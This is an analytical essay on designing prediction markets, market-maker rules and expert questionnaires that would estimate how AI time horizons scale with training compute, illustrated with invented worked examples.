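An expected Y of 5 corresponds to 32 hours, but the average horizon traders expect can be longer. If they think 16 and 64 hours are equally likely, the mean of Y is 5 but the mean horizon is 40 hours. A contract that paid in hours would give more weight to very long horizons, so one optimistic possibility could dominate its price. Y also needs a floor, because it is negative for horizons under an hour, and a cap, so that sellers know the most they could owe. The example also assumes that METR, or whoever measures the horizons, has harder tasks than METR's current ones, which give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

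Dividing one price by another magnifies small errors when a band is unlikely. If the top band cost $0.22 instead of $0.20, its expected Y would fall from 6 to about 5.5, and at $0.18 it would rise to about 6.7. Over that price range, the slope between the upper two bands could vary from about 0.5 to 1.7. Refunded contracts avoid this problem because their prices need no division.

Contracts that refund buyers when the condition fails have a different weakness: buyers lock up money for a bet that will probably be called off. If buyers could earn 4% elsewhere over the life of the contract, they would pay at most P(B) × E[Y | B] / (P(B) + 0.04). That comes to 3.53, 4.63 and 5.00 for the three bands, instead of 4, 5 and 6. The slope between the upper two bands would fall from 1 to 0.37, even if beliefs about AI stayed the same. Sellers also have to lock up money and would want more than the fair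 price, so the actual price could be above or below it, or nobody might trade. Paying interest on deposits would remove the problem. With joint contracts, a discount that lowers both prices by the same proportion cancels out when one price is divided by the other.

### Number, width and edges of the bands

Two bands give a single slope, so an operator needs at least three to see whether the curve bends. If expected Y in the example were 4, 5 and 5.3, traders would be predicting that the second tenfold increase will raise Y much less than the first. More bands would show the bend in more detail, but each would be less likely, and few people trade contracts on unlikely bands.

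Compute estimates are uncertain enough that some runs will land in the wrong band, even if each band is an order of magnitude wide. Suppose a quarter of the runs the estimator places in the top band belong in the middle one. If the time horizon depends on the true amount of compute, traders should price the top band at 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75. Errors in the other direction raise the middle band's price, so the measured curve is flatter than the one traders expect. Wider bands reduce these errors but hide any bend in the curve within a band.

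The midpoints can also mislead, since traders may expect compute to be spread unevenly within a band. By September 2025 Epoch AI had put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the largest run to date can't fall in the lower part of the bottom band. Traders may expect that any run above 10^28 will only just exceed it. If they expect average compute of 10^26.8 in the bottom band, 10^27.5 in the middle and 10^28.2 in the top, the slope is 2/1.4, or about 1.4 doublings per tenfold increase, rather than 1. An operator can measure these averages by adding a joint contract for each band that pays log10 of the compute. If the top band's contract costs $5.64, dividing by $0.20 gives the expected value of 28.2.

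Legal thresholds make poor band edges because developers may deliberately stay just below them. The Manifold question *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* was about this behavior. The proposed California law would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The question would count as a "Yes" if, for example, papers casually mentioned training to 90% of the limit, or there were four times as many open models just below it as above. With a band edge at such a limit, a small measurement error could put many models in the wrong band. The models on either side might also differ because some developers wanted to avoid the law, rather than because of the compute used.

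The lowest and highest bands should be open-ended in a real market. Otherwise a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would fall outside every band, a gap like the one in the Manifold question on open models. The operator then has to decide where to plot the open bands, and a contract that pays log10 of the compute is a more reliable basis for that decision than a guess.

### One date or several

All the contracts in the example refer to the same date. If they instead measured performance when somebody first passed 10^27 FLOP and then 10^28, the two measurements would be about 17 months apart at the recent growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The difference between the two prices would then include 17 months of better algorithms, so it would reveal little about what traders believe about the effect of compute at any one time. Using a single date removes that gap, though traders may still expect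 compute and algorithms to be ahead or behind together.

To separate the two, an operator can run the same bands for several fixed dates. Comparing bands within a date gives the slope, and comparing the same band across dates shows how much improvement traders expect at a given level of compute. Three bands and three dates require nine joint contracts and nine band contracts. But two years of growth at the recent rate would raise the likely size of the largest run by 1.4 orders of magnitude, for example from 10^27.5 to 10^28.9, and the run would then have almost no chance of falling in the bottom band. The operator therefore has to move the bands up for later dates, while keeping enough overlap to allow some comparisons between dates.

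The deadline for compute can be earlier than the deadline for performance, because an evaluator may need until March to measure the time horizon of a model finished in December. If both deadlines fell in December, the largest run could determine which band pays while the measured horizon came from an older, smaller model. A gap of several months makes this less likely, although better methods released during the gap could raise the measured horizon.

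### Ladders of thresholds

An expected value doesn't show how uncertain traders are. Electricity planners, for example, need to know how likely unusually high demand is, because a power shortage is costly. *Prediction Markets To Forecast Electricity Demand* (de Castro and Cramton, 2009) proposes a market for this, which is the closest published design to one for a compute–performance curve. Future demand depends on the price of electricity, since companies may decide against building an aluminium smelter if power is expensive. The paper therefore proposes contracts that pay $1 if the electricity price falls in a given range, and joint contracts that pay $1 if the price falls in that range and demand stays below a threshold. Dividing the joint contract's price by the first contract's price gives the probability that demand stays below the threshold, given an electricity price in that range.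 Repeating this for several thresholds gives the full distribution of demand.

The same method works when compute replaces the electricity price and the time horizon replaces demand. Here is an invented ladder for the top band of the example, where the band contract costs $0.20.

| Time horizon longer than | Price of the joint contract | Probability if the run is in the top band |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | $0.19 | 95% |
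| 32 hours | $0.15 | 75% |
| 64 hours | $0.10 | 50% |
| 128 hours | $0.05 | 25% |
| 256 hours | $0.01 | 5% |

Subtracting each probability from the one above it gives the chance of a horizon between those two thresholds, such as 25% for 64 to 128 hours. Treating each interval as its midpoint in Y gives a mean of 6, as before, and a standard deviation of about 1.3 doublings. Neighbouring bands differ by only one doubling on average, so these traders would expect the possible results of a 10^27.5 run and a 10^28.5 run to overlap a lot.

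A ladder also works better than a set of separate intervals when some contracts aren't traded. As de Castro and Cramton point out, each contract's price must lie between those of its neighbours, so their prices limit what an untraded contract's price can be. An operator can later add a threshold between two neighbouring contracts whose prices are far apart.

Real prices for different thresholds can be inconsistent. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, recovered distributions from Kalshi contracts on whether monthly US inflation would exceed rates such as 0.2%, 0.3% or 0.4%. Because of old quotes and the gap between buying and selling prices, a contract with a higher threshold sometimes cost more than one with a lower threshold, which implies a negative probability for the interval between them. He set such values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. He also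 had to choose a typical value for the open-ended intervals, a choice that also affects estimates for compute. If traders picture 4,096 hours (Y = 12) when they think of horizons above 256 hours, instead of the Y = 8.5 assumed above, the mean rises from 6 to almost 6.2.

The inflation prices were informative. For the headline rate, the market mean had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.169 percentage points, compared with 0.331 for repeating the previous month's figure. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, the market did no better than a moving average. The distribution was useful for spotting high inflation. One hour before the announcement, the market mean exceeded 0.4% in 8 of the 13 months when headline inflation did. The market put the chance of such a reading at 50% or more in 10 of those 13 months, and in one month when inflation stayed lower. Thirteen months is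 a small sample, and inflation traders get a new result every month, whereas traders in a compute market might wait years for one.

de Castro and Cramton also describe a cheaper way to measure uncertainty, which they credit to Wolfers and Zitzewitz. The exchange adds one contract that pays the square of the outcome, and the standard deviation is the square root of E[Y²] − (E[Y])². In the top band this contract would cost about $7.53 in joint form. But if the contract paying Y cost $1.21 instead of $1.20, the calculated standard deviation would drop from about 1.3 to 1.0. A ladder costs more to run but depends much less on a single cent.

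### What the platforms permit

Metaculus has the most developed system for conditional forecasts. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes pairing a parent question, which sets the condition, with a child question, which people forecast once assuming the parent resolves "Yes" and once assuming it resolves "No". In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. The platform scores only the forecast for the condition that occurs. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament, lists 50 such questions.

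Metaculus later allowed child questions with numerical answers, for which forecasters enter a full probability distribution on each branch. The parent must still be a yes-or-no question, so a single conditional question can compare the time horizon above and below 10^27 FLOP, but tracing a curve takes several parent questions.

The simplest method is to use one parent per band, and Metaculus lets a group's subquestions serve as parents. Only the "Yes" branches should go on the curve. In the example, the "Yes" branch for the middle band has an expected Y of 5. Its "No" branch combines the bottom and top bands and has an expected Y of (1.20 + 1.20)/0.50 = 4.8, so someone who compared the two might conclude that compute hardly matters.

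When parents are thresholds, the analyst has to calculate the expected Y for the middle band. Expected Y is (2.50 + 1.20)/0.70, or about 5.29, for "at least 10^27 FLOP" and 6 for "at least 10^28." The analyst multiplies each expected value by its parent's probability, subtracts the second product from the first, and divides by the middle band's probability of 0.50, which gives (0.70 × 5.29 − 0.20 × 6)/0.50 = 5. This works for means and for the probability of passing a threshold, but not for the medians that Metaculus displays. The analyst would need the full distributions, plus a separate forecast of how likely each parent is.

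Manifold moved away from refunds in 2024. Astral Codex Ten quotes a company notice saying that question creators could no longer cancel markets by resolving them N/A in typical cases, because some traders had already cashed out profits that the cancellation then took back. The notice suggested a multiple-choice market listing every combination of condition and outcome, which amounts to a set of joint contracts. With three compute bands and one time-horizon threshold, the market would need six answers. The probability of exceeding the threshold in a given band is the price of that band's "above the threshold" answer divided by the sum of the prices of its two answers.

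On the platform Seer, a trader first obtains tokens for an outcome of the parent market and then splits them into tokens for the outcomes of a conditional market, according to Seer's *Conditional market*. If the parent resolves differently, the conditional tokens become worthless. Suppose a token that pays $1 if the largest run is in the top band costs $0.20. A trader could split it into one token for horizons above 32 hours and one for shorter horizons. If the first trades for 0.75 of a top-band token, that price is itself the conditional probability, 75%. In dollars, the token's price is 0.75 × $0.20 = $0.15, as in the ladder.

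### Conditions that can take any value

The operator's choice of bands limits what traders can bet on. Gao, Chen and Pennock's *Betting on the Real Line* presents a market design that lets traders bet on any interval they like. Someone with a firm view about runs between 2 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP could bet on that range without waiting for the operator to list it.

In a forum comment, Tamay Besiroglu, who helped re-fit the Chinchilla formula, said he was excited about markets with continuous conditions, such as next year's GDP if the interest rate is set to r, or Sierra Leone's GDP in ten years if spending on bednets is x. A similar market for AI would estimate the expected time horizon if the largest run uses c FLOP, for any c.

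His comment is a short suggestion and doesn't specify a payout rule. Separate contracts for each exact value of c, refunded if compute turns out to be different, wouldn't work, because the probability of any exact value is practically zero and nearly every trade would be called off. One solution is to ask each forecaster for a formula f(c) and, once the true compute C and performance Y are known, penalize them by (Y − f(C))². The mean minimizes expected squared error, so forecasters do best by reporting f(c) = E[Y | C = c], the curve they believe in.

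A single outcome tests only one point on that curve. Suppose two forecasters both expect Y = 5 at 10^27.5 FLOP, but one expects a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0.2. If the largest run uses 10^27.5 FLOP, they get the same score even though they disagree about the effect of scale. Banded contracts have the same limitation, since only one band can pay. An honest report still gives the best expected score, but forecasters have little reason to work hard on the parts of the curve at compute levels they consider unlikely.

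### Asking the question in reverse

Some forecasting questions start from an outcome and ask how much compute will come with it. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023) asks how many FLOP the largest machine-learning training run will have used before gross world product (the world economy's total output) first grows by more than 30% in a year. The question is attractive because its answer seems to show how much compute AI needs to transform the economy.

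In July 2025 the median forecast was 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, with the middle half of the distribution between 6.9 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^31. By June 2026 the median on Metaculus was 5.5 × 10^30, about 37 times higher, with a range from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39. The number of forecasters had risen from seven to eight. With so few people, one new or revised forecast could have caused much of the change, so it is not good evidence of a shift in expert opinion. The 2025 forecast gave a 3% chance to less than 10^25 FLOP, even though Epoch AI's highest estimate that September was 50 times that amount. The question is scheduled to resolve in 2200, so forecasters have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date.

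Even with thousands of careful forecasters, the answer would differ from the amount of compute needed, because the largest run keeps growing during the wait for the economy to take off. Two forecasters might agree on what AI can do at each level of compute but disagree by two years on how quickly businesses will adopt it. At the recent growth rate, their answers would differ by a factor of 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude).

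There is also a mathematical obstacle that applies to reversed questions in general. A reversed question gives E[C | Y], the expected compute for a given level of performance, and turning its graph on its side does not give E[Y | C]. Writing X for log10 of compute, the slopes of the best straight lines in the two directions are

$$\text{slope of } Y \text{ on } X=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\qquad\text{slope of } X \text{ on } Y=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

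Each slope would be the inverse of the other only if compute and performance were perfectly correlated.

The three-band example shows how large the error can be. With each band at its midpoint, the variance of X is 0.49, and because the slope of Y on X is 1, the covariance is also 0.49. Suppose the variance of Y within every band is 1.65, as in the ladder. The total variance of Y is then 0.49 + 1.65 = 2.14. The slope of X on Y is 0.49/2.14, or 0.23, so each doubling of the time horizon goes with only 0.23 orders of magnitude more compute. Inverting that number gives 4.4 doublings per tenfold increase in compute, more than four times the one doubling traders believe in. The slope of X on Y is low because a long horizon may be due to better algorithms or data instead of a larger run, so learning that the horizon is long raises expected compute only a little.

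Reversed questions can still lead to the right curve if the operator collects more information. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=y\mid C\text{ in band})=\frac{P(C\text{ in band}\mid Y=y)\times P(Y=y)}{P(C\text{ in band})}$$

The operator therefore has to ask for the whole distribution of compute at every level of performance, and the probability of each level. The sum of the numerators gives the denominator. The Metaculus question covers only one level of economic growth, so its answer can't be converted into a curve.

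## Running the market: market makers, joint distributions and subsidy

The ladder in the last section had five thresholds for one band of compute. To offer the same ladder for three bands, an exchange needs 15 joint contracts and three band contracts. Repeating those 18 contracts for three dates brings the total to 54. Manifold's market on the Chinchilla exponent had a single contract and attracted six traders, so most of the 54 would probably never trade.

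### Why a grid of contracts trades thinly

On an ordinary exchange, a trader can buy only if somebody else wants to sell the same contract. Chen and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people avoid contracts with few counterparties, which leaves even fewer. Offers on rarely traded contracts are also risky. Suppose someone offers to sell "horizon above 64 hours, if the run is in the top band" for 50 cents, and a laboratory announces an impressive model overnight. Another trader will buy at the old price before the seller can react. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, concludes that traders will concentrate on a few contracts where they expect to find other traders.

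He also describes a case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they lack this information. For example, an engineer might have seen early results from a very large training run. Nobody sensible would take the other side of the engineer's bets, so the price never reflects those results. Even among better-matched traders, one person's profit is another's loss, so people who trade only for profit should wonder why the other side is so willing to trade.

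A sponsor who is willing to lose some money can solve both problems. The engineer can then profit at the sponsor's expense, and the sponsor gets a better forecast.

### A program that always quotes a price

An automated market maker is a program that will buy or sell any contract at a quoted price and raises a contract's price as people buy it. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) sets out in detail in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Forecasting projects such as SciCast and the Good Judgment Project have used this type of market maker.

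The exchange divides the possible outcomes into N cells, exactly one of which will occur, and sells a contract on each that pays $1 if its cell occurs. If q_i is the net number of contracts sold on cell i, the program calculates a cost function:

$$C(q)=b\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{q_i/b}\right)$$

A trader whose purchase changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). For a very small purchase, the price per contract is

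$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_{j}e^{q_j/b}}$$

These prices are always between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many contracts a trader must buy to move a price.

A compute market could combine the three bands from the earlier example with four bands for the time horizon (up to 16 hours, 16 to 32, 32 to 64, and above 64), making 12 cells. With equal starting prices, each contract costs 8.3 cents. If b is 1,000, a trader who buys 100 contracts on one cell pays 1,000 × ln((11 + e^0.1)/12), or $8.73, and raises that cell's price to 9.1 cents. If b were 100, the same purchase would cost $13.38 and raise the price to 19.8 cents.

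The sponsor's loss is limited because each trade is in effect a revised forecast with a logarithmic score. A trader who moves the probability of the true cell from p to p′ gains b × ln(p′/p). In the example, the buyer gains $100 − $8.73 = $91.27 if the chosen cell occurs, which equals 1,000 × ln(0.0913/0.0833) apart from rounding. If a second trader then moves the probability from p′ to p″, their combined gain is b × ln(p″/p), and the middle forecast cancels out. The sponsor therefore pays only for the difference between the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. Since the first forecast is 1/N and the last can't exceed 1, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln N, which here is 1,000 × ln 12, or about $2,485.

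Equal starting prices are the simplest choice, but Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected loss by starting from their own beliefs. If traders eventually become certain of the truth, that expected loss is b times the entropy of the starting probabilities, −Σ p_i ln p_i. In a market on the compute bands alone, starting at 30%, 50% and 20% instead of equal prices would lower the expected loss from $1,099 to $1,030. The worst-case loss would rise from $1,099 to $1,609, because traders gain more when an outcome the sponsor thought unlikely occurs.

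Finer bands cost little, since doubling the number of cells adds only b × ln 2, or $693, to the maximum loss. A joint market also costs no more than separate markets on its variables. With equal starting prices, the maximum loss is $1,099 for a market on the three compute bands and $1,386 for one on the four horizon bands, which together equal the joint market's $2,485. The joint market also lets traders bet on the relationship between compute and performance, although the same subsidy then has to pay for more kinds of information.

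### Betting on the relationship alone

The price of a compute band is the sum of the prices of its four cells. As with joint contracts, dividing a cell's price by its band's price gives a conditional probability. Because one program sets all the prices, they are always consistent with one another, whereas the prices of Kalshi's inflation contracts sometimes weren't.

A trader might have no opinion about how large the largest run will be, but think the market underrates what a run in the top band could do. At the starting prices, the top band has a probability of one third, and a horizon above 32 hours has a 50% chance if the run falls in that band. The trader thinks the chance should be 60%. To move the price to that level, the trader buys about 182 contracts on each of the band's two longer-horizon cells and sells about 223 on each of the two shorter-horizon cells. The sale exactly pays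 for the purchase. If the run is in the top band, the trader gains $182 if the horizon exceeds 32 hours and loses $223 if it doesn't. If the run is in another band, the trader neither gains nor loses money.

After the trade, the price of the top band is still one third. Hanson proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B never changes the probability of B, and that no other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes. With another rule, a trader who corrected the curve would also shift the forecast of compute, and someone else could profit by shifting it back.

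The logarithmic rule also preserves the conditional probabilities of other events. If the same market covered a benchmark score, the trade above wouldn't change the probability of reaching that score, given the compute band and the side of the 32-hour threshold. A specialist in benchmarks and a specialist in time horizons can therefore each correct part of the forecast without undoing the other's corrections.

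A market on compute and horizons at three dates would have 12³ = 1,728 cells, and the sponsor could lose up to $7,455. Computers can easily handle that many cells, and Hanson's *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* considers the software easy to build for up to millions of numbers. For much larger markets, the program has to approximate its prices, and a trader who found a pattern in the errors could repeatedly take money from the sponsor.

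### Laboratory tests

The Caltech economist John Ledyard and two colleagues tested such markets in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009). They compared simple markets, in which people trade on one variable at a time, with two kinds of market that also allow bets on combinations and conditional probabilities. One used a market maker, and the other was a call market, which collects offers and matches them at set times. They also had people report forecasts individually under a scoring rule, and tried two ways of merging those reports into a group forecast.

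In the smaller of the two environments, three people forecast three yes-or-no variables, which have 8 possible combinations and so 7 independent probabilities. In the larger, six people forecast eight variables, which have 256 combinations. Each person had different information, and only some of the variables were related. A compute market would probably also have too few traders for the number of probabilities they need to estimate. The 12-cell grid, with 11 independent probabilities, is close in size to the smaller environment.

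Hanson later wrote that laboratory experiments had confirmed that combinatorial markets are feasible and accurate. He designed the rule and helped run this test, so confirmation from another team would be more convincing. The experimenters also built real relationships into the variables and gave the subjects information about them, so a good market only had to combine what the subjects already knew. AI forecasters lack that advantage. They may all have learned the relationship between compute and performance from the same few published charts, and a market can't correct an error that all its traders share.

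### Contracts on continuous quantities

A grid treats runs of 1.1 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 FLOP as the same outcome. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) extends the logarithmic rule to outcomes on a continuous scale. The operator chooses which expected values to learn and sells a contract for each. To learn the mean and variance of a number x, it sells one contract that pays x and another that pays x². The two prices together give the variance, as in the last section.

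To set prices for all possible trades, the program needs a full probability distribution. It uses the one that has the required expected values and otherwise assumes as little as possible, in the sense of having the highest entropy. Distributions chosen in this way form what statisticians call an exponential family. When the contracts pay x and x², the family consists of the normal distributions. With φ(x) for the list of payouts and θ for the numbers of contracts sold, the cost function is

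$$C(\theta)=\ln\int e^{\theta\cdot\varphi(x)}\,dx$$

This is the earlier cost function with an integral in place of the sum and b set to 1. If the market starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, buying one contract that pays x moves the mean to 1 and leaves the variance unchanged. The price rises steadily from $0 to $1 during the purchase, so the contract costs 50 cents.

Traders don't have to believe the distribution is normal. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a trader's expected reward depends only on their expected values for x and x². Someone who thinks compute will be either very high or very low still does best by moving the prices to match their own mean and variance.

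The sponsor's loss is no longer guaranteed to be limited. If traders learn the exact value of x before the market closes, they can push the variance towards zero, and their total profit grows without limit. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Continuous-Outcome Market Makers* (Gao and Chen, 2010) proves a similar result for contracts that pay $1 if a number falls in an interval of the trader's choice. A trader who knows the answer can buy ever narrower intervals around it, each cheaper than the last for the same payout. Under the paper's assumptions, a market maker must either risk an unlimited loss or let its prices stop responding to trades. Setting a minimum width doesn't help, because a trader can construct a narrow interval by buying and selling wider ones that overlap.

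In *Cost Function Market Makers for Measurable Spaces*, Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan later designed a market maker that avoids this result for a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is limited because traders can concentrate probability on a single point, which Gao and Chen's framework excluded.

Compute markets hardly need such precision, since even good estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of three. An operator could cap the range and round compute to the nearest tenth of an order of magnitude. Hanson's 2003 paper proposes another solution, which he calls "sawtooth" assets. Suppose there are contracts centred on 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. If a run uses exactly 10^27 FLOP, the second contract pays $1. If it uses 10^27.3, the second pays 70 cents and the third pays 30 cents. Traders can use these contracts as conditions, much like bands, or combine them to bet on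 the expected logarithm of compute. A small revision to an estimate changes the payouts only slightly, whereas with bands it can move the whole payout from one band to another.

### From five contracts to a slope

When a market covers more than one variable, the operator can add contracts on the products of those variables. *Prediction Markets, Exponential Families and Graphical Models*, by Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, describes a market on a chain of related variables, with contracts that pay the value of each variable, its square, and its product with the next variable. The application to compute and performance below is hypothetical, and no known exchange has listed these contracts.

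Let x be log10 of the training compute of the largest run, and let y be the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon in hours. Five contracts pay x, y, x², y² and xy. Their prices give the slope of the best straight line through the traders' joint forecast:

$$\text{implied slope}=\frac{E[xy]-E[x]\,E[y]}{E[x^2]-E[x]^2}$$

For the three-band example, with each band at its midpoint, the price of x is 27.4, the price of y is 4.9, x² costs 751.25 and xy costs 134.75. The slope is then

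$$\frac{134.75-27.4\times4.9}{751.25-27.4^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.49}=1$$

This is one doubling of the time horizon per tenfold increase in compute, as before. The price of the y² contract lets us calculate how strongly traders expect compute and performance to be correlated, though we don't need it for the slope. With the spread used in the last section, the contract would cost about 26.15, which implies a correlation of 0.48.

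In this market, as in the grid, a trader can bet on compute without changing the slope. Under Abernethy and colleagues' formula, buying the x contract changes the expected value of every other variable in proportion to its covariance with x. In the example, a purchase that raises expected x by 0.1 also raises expected y by 0.1, so the market's forecast moves along the line.

Small price errors can change the slope a lot, because the calculation subtracts large numbers that are almost equal. If the xy contract cost 134.80 instead of 134.75, a difference of less than 0.04%, the slope would change by a tenth, to 0.54/0.49, or about 1.1. Errors in the price of x can matter more. If x cost 27.41 instead of 27.40, the implied variance of compute would be 751.25 − 751.31, which is negative, and the slope would be meaningless. A market maker of this type never quotes such prices, because it derives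 them all from one distribution, but five contracts on an ordinary exchange could easily have them.

Prices are much easier to work with if the operator centres the variables before the market opens, picking round numbers near the expected values and defining u = x − 27.5 and v = y − 5. In the example, u and v each cost −0.1, and u² and uv each cost 0.5, so the slope is (0.5 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.01) = 1. If the price of u is now wrong by 0.01, the slope changes only to 0.998. An error of 0.05 in the uv price still changes the slope by about 0.1, but the error is now 10% of the price, so traders are far more likely to notice and correct it. Negative prices would confuse people, so the exchange could add a fixed dollar amount to each contract's payout.

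Centring doesn't help with curves that bend, because the normal distribution allows only a straight line. For the bent curve in the last section, where expected y was 4, 5 and 5.3, the five contracts would give a single slope of about 0.69. The 12-cell grid looks like the better choice for a first market. It could show the bend, its sponsor can't lose more than a known amount, and Ledyard's team tested the same kind of combinatorial market in the laboratory.

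In both designs, the opening prices matter if few people trade. Equal opening prices in the grid imply a slope of zero, meaning that performance is unrelated to compute. Cautious traders may not move the market all the way to their beliefs. In Abernethy and colleagues' model of risk-averse traders, the market's final state is a weighted average of its opening state and the traders' beliefs. Suppose the five-contract market opens with a slope of zero, and all traders believe the slope is 1 and agree on the scatter around the line. If each trader's belief has the same weight as the opening state, one trader would move the slope to 0.5 and four would move it to 0.8. The operator should therefore publish the opening slope alongside the final one, and could open with a slope estimated from past models.

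### Capability that no single benchmark measures

Some market designs treat performance as a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which affects several measurements. Traders bet on a system's underlying capability, and the market pays out according to its benchmark scores.

A simple version has two levels of capability. Suppose a highly capable system has a 90% chance of passing each of two benchmarks, a less capable one has a 20% chance, and the two results are independent once the level is known. If both levels are equally likely, the chance of passing both tests is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 42.5%. A trader who raises the probability of high capability to 70% raises the chance of passing both to 57.9%. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, the trader gains $309 if the system passes both tests and loses $490 if it fails both.

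A compute market could let the probability of high capability vary by compute band. The curve would then depend less on any one benchmark, and the terms could allow the market to settle on the remaining benchmarks if a publisher withdrew one. But traders would have to agree on what "high capability" means, since it is defined only by the assumed pass rates. Anyone who changed those rates would change the meaning of everyone else's bets. Settling on a published index avoids that confusion, but the index could still be revised later.

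### Money tied up in bets that may never count

The trader who raised the top band's figure from 50% to 60% must deposit $223 to cover the possible loss. If 60% is right, the trader's expected gain is about $20 when the largest run falls in the top band. The chance of that is one in three, so the overall expected gain is $6.71, less than the $8.93 the deposit would have earned elsewhere in a year at 4% interest. The trader does better by betting less and leaving the price at about 54%, so the market never fully reflects the trader's belief. The incentive to correct a band's price is weaker when the band is less likely.

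A larger subsidy wouldn't help with this, because doubling b doubles both the profit and the deposit. Hanson (2003) proposes letting people use their existing bets as collateral for new ones. He argues that requiring a cash deposit for every bet discourages corrections to small parts of a forecast, since these tie up about as much money as larger corrections but can earn less. The program can instead check that the trader could pay in every cell.

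Conditional bets on compute suit this approach because only one band can occur. Suppose the trader thinks the market is wrong by the same amount in all three bands and bets on each. Separate contracts would require three deposits, or $669 in total. But the trader can lose only one of the three bets, so a single deposit of $223 is enough. The expected gain is now $20, because one of the bets will certainly count. The trader would then move all three prices to about 58%, and interest on the deposit would close the rest of the gap.

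### Who might pay

Empiricrafting proposes that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors pay for markets on AI. A sponsor can stake its own money on both sides of a contract, which leaves it holding whatever bets others didn't want. It can also pay traders who post offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Polymarket has a feature for such sponsorship, and according to the essay, Kalshi may add one. On an ordinary exchange, the sponsor would have to divide its budget among dozens of contracts, whereas a joint market maker applies the whole subsidy to every cell.

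According to the essay, nobody knows how much sponsorship is enough, but the logarithmic rule allows a rough estimate. A Metaculus employee who commented on the essay mentioned a tournament on AI and jobs with a prize pool of $35,000. If a sponsor risked that amount on the 12-cell market, b would be about 14,100. A trader who corrected a 10-point error in all three compute bands could expect to gain about $280, which would hardly pay for a day's research. For that expected gain to reach $10,000, the sponsor would have to risk about $1.2 million. The expected gain grows roughly with the square of the error, so correcting a 20-point error would earn about four times as much as correcting a 10-point one. The sponsor may get back part of its stake, since it loses the full amount only if traders end up certain of the right cell.

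AI laboratories can afford to subsidize these markets and have a clear interest in the forecasts, but the risk of insider trading makes them awkward sponsors. A laboratory that let its staff trade would be paying them to reveal its plans, but banning them would exclude much of the knowledge it wanted the market to collect.

Investors in data centres have fewer conflicts of this kind, but everyone can see a public price, so each investor would rather let another pay for the market. Hanson mentions this free-riding as a reason to expect too little information on some topics. A donor or a government agency is therefore perhaps the most plausible sponsor for a public market on compute and performance, particularly an agency that has to decide whether to limit training runs.

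## Getting the relationship from expert panels and from separate forecasts

If no sponsor will subsidise a market, the organiser can instead recruit a panel and pay each member to answer a fixed list of questions, including ones that no trader would bother with. In a market, engineers who know about very large runs might trade only the top compute band, while benchmark specialists trade only the middle one. The slope between the two prices would then partly reflect differences of opinion between the two groups. Each panelist answers for every band and so supplies a whole curve.

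Having each panelist's whole curve can change the estimated slope. Suppose three panelists forecast Y, the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon in hours, for a largest run of 10^27 FLOP and one of 10^28. The first expects 3 and 6, the second 5 and 5.5, and the third 6 and 6.2. The median forecast rises from 5 to 6, which suggests one doubling of the time horizon per tenfold increase in compute, but the median of the panelists' own slopes (3, 0.5 and 0.2) is 0.5. Means don't have this problem, because the average slope always equals the slope of the averages (here 1.2), though one extreme panelist can move a mean a long way.

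A panel can also collect the reasons behind experts' forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from 339 experts, who wrote much of the 1.7 million words of explanation that the researchers analysed. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which an organiser would miss by collecting only one best guess per person.

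A panel's main weakness is that a fixed fee gives people little reason to think hard. Accuracy prizes help, but as in a market, only the forecast for the compute band that occurs can be scored.

### A questionnaire for a curve

Four questions would be enough for a first attempt. The organiser would also have to name the source of the compute estimates and the success rate for the time horizon.

1. What is the probability that the largest training run completed by the deadline uses less than 10^27 FLOP, from 10^27 to 10^28, or more than 10^28?
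2. If it uses less than 10^27 FLOP, what is the probability that the longest time horizon published within three months of the deadline exceeds 16 hours? And 32, 64 and 128 hours? Please answer again for each of the other two bands.
3. What are your probabilities for the same four thresholds if you don't know how large the largest run is?
4. What else did you imagine being different between a world where the largest run is in the bottom band and one where it is in the top band?

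The third question can be used to check whether each panelist's answers are consistent. A panelist might give the bands probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and put the chance of a horizon above 32 hours at 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. The overall chance must be 0.3 × 25% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 75%, or 47.5%. If the panelist answers 60% to the third question, at least one answer has to change, even though 60% looks reasonable alone. The survey software can show the panelist the calculation and let them decide which answer to revise. The questionnaire uses thresholds because, as with Metaculus' conditional questions, medians can't be combined this way.

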